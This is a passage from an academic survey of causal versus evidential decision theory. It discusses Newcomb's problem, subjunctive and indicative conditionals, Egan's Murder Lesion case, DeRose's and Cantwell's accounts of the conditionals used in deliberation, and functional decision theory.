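- Both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000.

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever her credence that the million is there, so the comparison doesn't depend on using 0.5.

Stalnaker gave the same verdict in his letter. He added that someone who has taken both boxes should bet that she won't get the million, and that if she had taken only one box, she should have bet that she would get it. This gives her no reason to wish she had taken one box, since doing so would have changed only the fair betting odds and not the facts.

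Stalnaker also wanted a single principle for cases where an act is partly a cause and partly a sign. He imagined a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition to cancer tends to go with a nervous temperament that inclines people to smoke. Suppose that 30% of smokers and 10% of other people get cancer, and that the man is as likely to smoke as not. His conditional credence in cancer is 0.3 given smoking and 0.1 given not smoking. But if the genetic explanation is right, his risk is 0.2 whatever he does. His credence that he would get cancer if he smoked is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25, and his credence that he would get it if he didn't is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. He should therefore count smoking as adding 10 percentage points to his risk, rather than the 20-point difference between his conditional credences.

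### From the two conditionals to a rule for choosing

That English has two kinds of conditional doesn't by itself settle which kind should guide choice. The step from one to the other needs an argument such as this:

1. A person can reasonably give different credences to the epistemic and the nearness conditional with the same antecedent and consequent.
2. Where the antecedent is her own act, the credences can differ because the act is evidence about something that it doesn't affect.
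3. In choosing, she should give no weight to what an act indicates about things it doesn't affect.
4. So where the two credences differ in this way, she should weigh outcomes by her credence in the nearness conditional, which is subjunctive.

An evidential decision theorist rejects premise 3. She can agree with everything Gibbard holds about the Oswald pair and the riverboat and still think that the rational act is the one an agent would be happiest to learn she will do. Stalnaker offered little argument against this view beyond remarking that "only an ostrich" would treat such evidence as a reason to act.

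Gibbard gives a fuller defense in his *Reply to Commentators*, where he argues that a person comparing two options has to use the same credences about the relevant factors for both. Evidential decision theory breaks this rule in Newcomb's problem, since it rates one-boxing with a credence of 0.9 in the million and two-boxing with a credence of 0.1. If the agent uses 0.9 for both, the expected payoffs are 900,000 for one box and 901,000 for two. If she uses 0.1 for both, they are 100,000 and 101,000. Taking both boxes has an expected payoff 1,000 higher whatever credence she uses, as long as she uses the same one for both options.

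Gibbard acknowledges that some philosophers find evidential decision theory reasonable and so reject this rule. But an evidentialist could instead accept the rule and ask which factors are relevant. The two states could be "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". The agent's credence that the predictor is right is 0.9 whichever act she supposes, so she uses the same credences for both options. One-boxing is then worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000.

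A defender of Gibbard will answer that whether the predictor is right depends on what the agent does, while the contents of the box do not. That is a good reason to choose the contents as the states only if one already accepts premise 3. Gibbard and Harper made a closely related point in 1978 with the story of King David, who wants Bathsheba but fears that taking her would provoke a revolt. David would rather have her whether or not there is a revolt, so if he used the same credence in a revolt for both acts, he would take her and ignore the risk that doing so would provoke one. The states must therefore be independent of the act in some sense. Gibbard and Harper showed that requiring causal independence gives U and requiring evidential independence gives V, so the demand for the same credences does not decide between U and V.

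Evidentialists also have cases in which holding credences constant looks foolish. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, for example, Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 pays $10 if P is true and costs her $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and costs her $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is $9 better either way. Let P be the proposition that the past was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2, and suppose that the past determines everything she does. Then she loses $1 if she takes Bet 1, because P is false, and wins $1 if she takes Bet 2, because P is true. Suzie can't change the past, so by the counterfactual formula she should use the same credence in P for both bets and choose Bet 1, which is sure to lose. Defenders of causal decision theory have answers to such deterministic cases. Fusco, for instance, compares the laws of nature to a predictor. Still, premise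 3 looks much less obvious here than when the only evidence comes from a fallible predictor.

### Chance and the weights in the formula

Even someone who accepts premise 3 may doubt that credences in subjunctives are suitable weights. The weights in an average have to sum to 1, and on Lewis's theory credences in subjunctives may add up to less than 1.

Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes how the formula can give a bet the wrong value. Someone asks $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, so anyone who takes it loses either $99 or $100. Suppose the nearest worlds where you take the bet include some where the coin lands heads and some where it lands tails. Then "If I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "If I took the bet, I would lose $100" are both false. Your credence in each is 0, so the formula gives the bet a value of 0, the same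 as declining it.

Lewis thought this objection decisive against Gibbard and Harper's version, and repaired it in *Causal decision theory* (1981). His agent divides her credence among "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies how the things she cares about do and don't depend on what she does. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis, the value of an act is

Σ P(K) × D(A and K).

For Lewis, a dependency hypothesis consists of subjunctive conditionals about chances, such as "If I took the bet, there would be a chance of 1/2 that I lose $99 and a chance of 1/2 that I lose $100." This conditional can be true even if there is no fact about which loss would result. An agent who is certain of this hypothesis values the bet at −$99.50 and declines it. When there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce, Lewis's formula gives the same values as Gibbard and Harper's.

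One can also keep the original formula by holding that there is always such a fact, even about how an untossed coin would have landed. Gallow notes that the philosopher Brian Hedden favors the original formula for this reason. The fact must be determinate, because if the coin would have landed either heads or tails but it is indeterminate which, neither subjunctive about the bet is determinately true.

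The formula's result also depends on how the states are described. *An argument against some causal decision theories* gives an example in which it is raining hard and you are 80% sure that you will stay in. You value a dry walk at 5, a wet walk at −5 and staying in at no more than 1. You could describe the state "no rain" as "either there is no rain, or I walk if and only if I don't actually walk". The added clause is a contradiction, but in "If I were to walk, ...", the word "actually" still refers to the real world. If you in fact stay in, the clause is true in the nearest world where you walk. So your credence that the redescribed state would obtain if you walked is at least 0.8, and the formula gives walking a value of at least 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3, which is more than the value of staying in. A defender of the formula can exclude descriptions containing "actually", but then not every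 accurate list of states can be used.

Hunter and Richter (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's paradox*, disputed Gibbard and Harper's claims about the truth values and probabilities of the subjunctives in Newcomb's problem. The calculation above assumes that the agent has the same credence in "If I took one box, the million would be there" and "If I took both boxes, the million would be there." Yet *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that, while still undecided, she has very good reason to assert "If I took both boxes, I would get only the thousand." If her credence is 0.9 both in that conditional and in "If I took one box, the million would be there," then even the counterfactual formula gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Gibbard and Harper's verdict thus requires a reading of the subjunctives on which the contents of the box stay the same whatever she does.

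Bradley's *Probabilities of Counterfactuals* (2021) gives a general account of these probabilities that can support such a reading. On this account, a person's credence in a subjunctive is her best estimate of the conditional credence of an expert who reasons faultlessly and knows as much about the world as anyone could at the time. In Newcomb's problem, the expert knows at the moment of choice what is in the box. The expert's conditional credence in the million is therefore 1 if it is there and 0 if it isn't, whichever act the expert supposes. The agent doesn't know whether the million is there, so her estimate is 0.5 for both acts.

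### Taking one's own act as evidence

Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper also contains a short proof about how credence in a subjunctive changes when a person supposes its antecedent true. The Gibbard–Harper lemma is:

P(A □→ C | A) = P(C | A).

The proof takes three steps:

1. By the definition of conditional credence, P(A □→ C | A) is P((A □→ C) and A) / P(A).
2. Where A is true, the nearest A-world is the actual world, so A □→ C is true exactly if C is true. So "(A □→ C) and A" is true in the same worlds as "C and A".
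3. The ratio is therefore P(C and A) / P(A), which is P(C | A).

The proof works on both Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories, since on both, no other world is as near to the actual world as the actual world itself. In Lewis's three-world example, credence in the nearest-world conditional starts at 2/3. Supposing that A is true rules out the one world where A is false, which lowers that credence to 1/2, the same as the conditional credence.

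In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan published a case called Murder Lesion as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator, and she wants to shoot only if she will hit him. A certain brain lesion makes people likely to shoot and also ruins their aim, but Mary thinks she probably doesn't have it and probably won't shoot. Joyce (2012) puts the value of shooting at 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, and not shooting at 0.

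Suppose Mary's credence that she will shoot is 0.2, and her credence in having the lesion is 0.8 given that she shoots and 0.05 given that she doesn't. Her overall credence in the lesion is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. Shooting doesn't cause the lesion, so the counterfactual expected utility of shooting is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2, and she should shoot. The evidential expected utility of shooting is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−30) = −22.

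Egan thinks Mary clearly shouldn't shoot. Her confidence that she would hit the dictator depends on her expecting not to shoot, and she can foresee that she will lose that confidence if she shoots. Egan suggests she should weigh outcomes by the credence she would have in each subjunctive conditional after learning of her act, P(A □→ S | A). This seems to be a third option, since it keeps the subjunctive conditional but takes account of the evidence that the act provides.

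Fusco points out that by the lemma, P(A □→ S | A) equals P(S | A), so the revised formula is Jeffrey's. It gives −22 for shooting, as Egan wants. But in Newcomb's problem it gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both, although Egan agrees with Gibbard and Harper that one should take both. Fusco proves that the formula still reduces to Jeffrey's with Lewis's repair. When A is true, "If A were so, the chance of S would be x" is true exactly if the chance of S is x, so updating on the act again gives the conditional credence.

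Causal decision theorists can therefore reply, as Gibbard does, that Egan's proposal is the evidential reasoning they already reject in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard also objects that Egan, too, compares options using different credences. Ahmed (2010) likewise argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb cases don't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. Fusco instead questions whether credences in subjunctives about chance change by conditionalization. These subjunctives may be more like "might" claims. Someone who learns that it might rain should end up with some credence in rain, but conditionalizing on a proposition can't raise a credence of zero.

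Mary's choice remains difficult under all of these replies. With Joyce's payoffs, shooting has a positive counterfactual expected utility only while her credence in the lesion is below 0.25. As she becomes surer that she will shoot, that credence rises toward 0.8, and shooting then looks worse than not shooting. Cantwell argues in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* that Egan's judgment and the causal calculation rely on different descriptions of Mary's situation, so the case is not a counterexample. But he grants that causal decision theory can recommend acts that look like mistakes as soon as one has decided on them.

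Gibbard supplied an even less stable case for the 1978 paper. A man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city using a reliable prediction of where the man will be. The more he expects to be in one city, the better the other looks. In 2022 Gibbard wrote that such instability still baffled him.

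## Which conditionals an agent should deliberate with

Gibbard and Harper assumed that a person weighing an act asks what would happen if she were to do it. But people also deliberate with "will", as in "If we take a cab, we won't be late." In 1981 Gibbard classified only past-tense conditionals, so he left open how to classify "If Pete calls, he'll win", said while Pete is still deciding. If it is an epistemic conditional, Zack should be about 91% confident of it, and Pete would be foolish to act on it. If it is a nearness conditional, Zack should be only 10% confident of it, and people who deliberate with "will" already use the kind of conditional that Gibbard and Harper recommended.

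### DeRose's case for indicatives

In 2010 Keith DeRose argued that the conditionals of deliberation are indicatives. Part of his evidence, which Daniel Dohrn reviews in *DeRose on the Conditionals of Deliberation*, comes from pairs of conditionals such as "If I tempt Eve, she will sin, but if I were to tempt her, she wouldn't." This sounds like a contradiction, whereas the two Oswald sentences are compatible. DeRose concluded that the "will" and "were to" forms mean nearly the same thing, and that both are indicatives, like "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did."

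A well-supported indicative conditional can be bad advice. In DeRose's version of the riverboat story, Sigmund knows that Pete has learned his opponent's cards, so he accepts "If Pete calls, he will win." Snoopy has seen that Pete holds the losing hand and accepts "If Pete calls, he will not win." If Pete hears both while deciding, he should act on Snoopy's. DeRose also describes Sophie, who is choosing between a seminary and the army. She knows that choosing the seminary would be strong evidence that she has a genetic condition that almost always kills people before they are 40. She therefore has good grounds to accept "If I go to seminary, I will die before the age of 40." But that conditional gives her no reason to join the army, because her choice can't change her genes.

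DeRose's explanation is that these conditionals rest on backtracking. Sophie supposes that she goes to the seminary, reasons back to the condition that would explain her choice, and then forward to her early death. Such a conditional can be acceptable to an observer but useless to the person choosing. According to DeRose, the "were to" form shows that a conditional doesn't depend on backtracking, which is why Sigmund shouldn't say "If Pete were to call, he would win."

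DeRose's view therefore doesn't lead to evidential decision theory, even though he takes the conditionals of deliberation to be indicatives. Excluding backtracking has much the same effect as using Gibbard and Harper's nearness conditional, since both stop Sophie from treating her career as a way to avoid a disease. DeRose and Gibbard disagree more about how English works than about what Sophie should do.

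### Whether backtracking is the fault

David Barnett disputed both DeRose's account of how the two forms differ and his view of which one should guide choice. Barnett charged, among other things, that DeRose had put the concept of deliberation into the meaning of these sentences, which makes them too hard to understand. A small child can understand "If you were to drop the glass, it would break" without having that concept. DeRose (2012) rejects the charge and adds that, on his theory, the two forms do differ in literal content, in ways that matter to deliberation.

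Dohrn doubts that Sigmund needs to backtrack. Sigmund knows Pete's method, which is to find out the cards and call only if his own are better, and he can derive "If Pete calls, he will win" directly from that. The conditional is useless to Pete because it holds only while he follows the method. If Pete reasoned "If I call, I'll win, so I should call", his calling would no longer show that he had the better hand. Dohrn generalizes that a conditional is useless in a deliberation if it is acceptable only so long as the deliberation doesn't rely on it. This criterion fits Pete's case well, but it doesn't exclude the conditional that causal decision theorists need to exclude in Newcomb's problem, "If I take one box, I'll get the million". The predictor can foresee the choice of someone who reasons from that conditional as well as anyone else's, so it remains acceptable even when the agent relies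 on it.

Dohrn also thinks that backtracking can be a legitimate part of deliberation. He cites another of Egan's cases, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Egan judges that Paul shouldn't press it, and the reason depends on inferring from the pressing what Paul must be like. Causal decision theorists dispute this judgment, as they do in Murder Lesion. In a more everyday example of Dohrn's, someone thinks he should go to an exhibition only out of love for the art. He realizes that if he goes, it will be out of snobbery, so he stays at home. But he could reach the same decision without backtracking, because even with his actual motives held fixed, it is true that if he went, he would be going out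 of snobbery.

Krzyżanowska (2020), in *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, agrees with DeRose that indicatives can guide choice, but she proposes a different test for the useless ones. On her account, an indicative expresses an inference from the antecedent to the consequent. The inference can be deductive, inductive (based on statistics) or abductive (from a fact to its best explanation). A conditional is useless to the chooser if it depends on an abductive step. For example, Bob sees his friend Charlie at a car dealer's and says, "If Charlie buys a Maserati, he will be able to afford a five-star hotel." Bob infers that Charlie must be rich because that would best explain the purchase. But Charlie is short of money and can't get rich by buying the car. By contrast, "If Charlie buys a Maserati, he will have to pay at least €100,000" is inferred from the price list and could be very useful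 to him.

Krzyżanowska argues that a conditional can involve backtracking and still be useful, and that it can be useless without backtracking. "If Malcolm wants to have a well-paid job, he should study law" can rest on reasoning back from the job to what would lead to it, yet it is good advice. DeRose could answer that this reasoning goes from a goal to the means, whereas Sophie's goes from an act to its causes. Krzyżanowska's example of a useless conditional without backtracking is that if Felix wears an extravagant purple jacket, there is almost nothing he couldn't wear. Wearing it would be a sign of confidence, so the conditional doesn't help Felix become confident. One might reply that this example does involve backtracking, because the confidence is the kind of prior cause DeRose had in mind.

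Her test also has trouble with Newcomb's problem. An agent can accept "If I take one box, I'll get the million" purely because the predictor has usually been right. This inference is inductive and has no explanatory step, so the test doesn't exclude the conditional, but a causal decision theorist needs to exclude it.

### Zack's credence in "If Pete calls, he'll win"

Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, groups future conditionals with past subjunctives. He distinguishes live possibilities, which can still come about, from dead ones, which once could have come about but no longer can. Before the shooting, "If Oswald doesn't shoot Kennedy, someone else will" is about the live possibilities in which Oswald doesn't shoot. After the shooting, "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is about the same possibilities, which are now dead. "If Oswald didn't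 shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is about the past as it went, since only one past is still live. If Oswald was the killer, Cantwell says, this last conditional has no truth value, and people accept it because of their conditional credence.

Gibbard came to accept Cantwell's grouping in his *Reply to Commentators*. He had long been inclined to think that "will" conditionals are nearness conditionals, but he "chickened out" in 1981 because his examples gave inconclusive results. In 2022 he proposed testing the idea by asking how confident Zack should be that if Pete calls, he'll win. Gibbard's intuition is that Zack should have low confidence, because Pete probably has the losing hand, and this intuition supports the nearness reading. He would express the epistemic thought differently, as "If Pete calls, that will mean he's going to win."

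Gibbard admits that he can't dictate how anyone hears "If Pete calls, he will win", and other philosophers hear it differently. DeRose, Dohrn and Krzyżanowska all treat it as acceptable for someone in Zack's position. Perhaps the sentence is ambiguous. In *Future conditionals* (2004), Morton gives the example of a possible bomb and a woman, Lara, who won't touch a live one. One can say "If Lara touches it, it will explode", thinking of what a touch would do, or "If Lara touches it, it will not explode", because her touching it would show that it wasn't live. If both are acceptable, a chooser can't tell from the word "will" which kind of conditional she is using.

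Although Cantwell groups "will" conditionals with "would" conditionals, he calls Gibbard and Harper's choice of the subjunctive unfortunate. Subjunctives can be about possibilities that are no longer live, so using them can lead an agent to think "If I were to take both boxes, the predictor might have foreseen it and left the closed box empty." Nobody would say the indicative "If I take both boxes, the past is different from the actual past." Cantwell therefore uses indicatives in the causal formula and restricts them to live possibilities.

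The result depends on whether the agent's choice is open. Suppose her choice is open but the contents of the closed box are already settled. In Newcomb's problem with the earlier numbers, her credence that she will find the million is 0.5 for either choice, so taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, as it does on Gibbard and Harper's formula. Now suppose that her choice is also settled, but she doesn't know what it is. "If I take one box, I'll get the million" then has a truth value only if she will take one box. Cantwell defines a conditional's probability as the probability that it is true given that it has a truth value, which here is 0.9. Taking one box therefore has the higher expected utility, as it does on Jeffrey's formula. By the same reasoning, Zack's credence in "If Pete calls, he'll win" should be 0.1 if Pete's choice is open and 0.91 if it is settled. Many causal decision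 theorists would find this dependence hard to accept, because they think that one should take both boxes whether or not determinism is true.

### Which "would" should guide choice

Using "would" or "were to" doesn't rule out backtracking either. Lewis gave the example of Jim and Jack, who quarreled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But one can also reason that Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Dohrn points out that a speaker who reasons this way can just as well conclude that Jack would help if Jim were to ask him later today, which goes against DeRose's account of "were to".

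The same two readings appear in Newcomb's problem. Imagine someone who took both boxes, faced a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Gallow notes that many people can hear each of these as true:

- If you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so you would have got the million.
- If you had taken one box, the predictor would still have expected you to take both, so you would have got nothing.

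Causal decision theorists need the reading on which the prediction stays the same. *Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether ordinary English supports them. A man who insists on eight hours' sleep and got up at eight can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed earlier.

The paper allows, however, that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they want. They have a reason to want it, since backtracking can lead to bad advice. *Why would you do that?* describes a person who is afraid of heights and sensibly stays away from a cliff edge. If she had gone to the edge, it would presumably have been because she wasn't afraid, and going there without fear would have been better than staying away. A theory that lets her motives vary with the act would therefore imply that she should have gone, even though she is afraid and can't choose not to be.

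*Two-boxing is irrational* gives a further argument that applies even if the prediction stays fixed. Some aims can be stated only with a subjunctive conditional. According to the paper, such an aim justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it yields a plain aim, one that can be stated without such a conditional. For instance, a negotiator wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He believes the rival would have made $1 million, so his plain aim is to make more than $1 million. That justifies choosing a $2 million deal over a $900,000 one. By contrast, suppose someone has decided to take both boxes in order to get more than he would by taking one. He believes that the closed box is empty and that he would get nothing by taking it alone, so his plain aim is to get more than nothing. But he still accepts that if he takes only the closed box, he will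 get the million. One-boxing also serves the plain aim, so the aim can't justify taking both.

A causal decision theorist can reply that this principle would also rule out sensible acts. Suppose that the person considering therapy finds her decision to go the best evidence of how anxious she is. Once she has decided to go, she puts her anxiety at 8 out of 10 and expects therapy to reduce it to 6. Her aim is simply to get below 8. But she thinks that if she stays away, she is probably a calm person with a score of 3, so staying away would serve that aim too. The principle implies that she can't justify going, although therapy would help her.

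But holding the past fixed isn't always good advice, as the case of Suzie's two bets suggested. Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) describes Simone, who can bet on a proposition H about the past. She wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Her credence in H is 0.99, but she knows that H and the laws of nature together determine that she won't bet. If she holds H fixed, betting has an expected value of 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or about $9,900. Yet she could win only if the laws were different, so in practice betting can only lose her $10.

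Sandgren and Williamson accept that "If I were to bet, I would win a car" may be true, but they consider it irrelevant to Simone's choice. Their rule is to exclude any combination of act and circumstances that the agent is certain would violate the laws, and then rescale the remaining credences to add up to 1. Betting is then worth −$10 and refusing is worth 0. In Newcomb's problem the agent normally isn't certain that any combination would violate the laws, so the rule excludes nothing and still recommends taking both boxes. Other causal decision theorists instead allow a little backtracking, holding that if Simone had bet, the distant past would have been slightly different at the microscopic level, so H would have been false and she would have lost. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers a theory of subjunctives on which neither the laws nor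 the initial conditions would have been different.

### Whether counterfactual decision theory is causal

Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that a decision theory based on counterfactuals differs from causal decision theory and is better. In one of his cases, you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else has already thrown a rock that will break it if you do nothing. If you throw yours, which takes some effort, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window would break anyway, so you have no reason to throw. Hedden grants that the existing versions of causal decision theory also imply this. He objects that they therefore depart from the theory's guiding idea, which is to judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

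Gallow answers that "cause" can mean two things. Your throw would be the cause of this particular breaking, and you would deserve the blame for it, but whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. What people control depends on what they influence, and Gallow reads Lewis and the other founders of the theory as meaning influence, even if they sometimes wrote loosely about causing good results.

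Hedden also objects that causal decision theory ignores the value of an act done for its own sake, because no act causes itself. Gallow replies that the formula evaluates each act together with each state, so it already includes that value. Suppose you would enjoy a walk before dinner, and dessert is equally likely to be cake or jello. If the walk and the cake are worth 2 each and the jello is worth 0, walking is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 and staying at home is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

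Gibbard has a similar example, but he takes it as a reason to change the theory's name from "causal" to "instrumental" expected utility. His conditional is "If you were to nod, you would be indicating agreement." Nodding doesn't cause you to indicate agreement, yet the conditional could matter a great deal if someone had just praised an atrocity. Krzyżanowska's example "If you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog" is similar, since buying the dog doesn't make it friendly. These examples support Hedden's doubts about the word "causal", but they don't show that the theories recommend different acts.

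### Supposing a different output

Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses another kind of supposition. The agent supposes that her decision procedure gives a different output wherever it runs, including inside a predictor's model of her. In Newcomb's problem the prediction then changes along with her choice, so she takes one box. Critics object that nobody has given such suppositions a clear semantics. A fixed procedure with a fixed input can have only one output, so supposing another means supposing something impossible, and on Lewis's theory every subjunctive with an impossible antecedent is true by default. William MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. If one calculator shows "4" for 2 + 2 and a foreign one shows "–4", whether they run the same procedure seems to depend on what the foreign users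 mean by the dash. A recent reply does without a general theory of impossible suppositions. The agent tries to match the inputs and outputs of her own decision-making with those of the other process, allowing for differences in labeling such as the dash. If she can check the match and gain by using it, she treats the two outputs as varying together. Otherwise she reasons causally, so she would still take both boxes if the predictor had relied on a gene that merely correlates with her choice.
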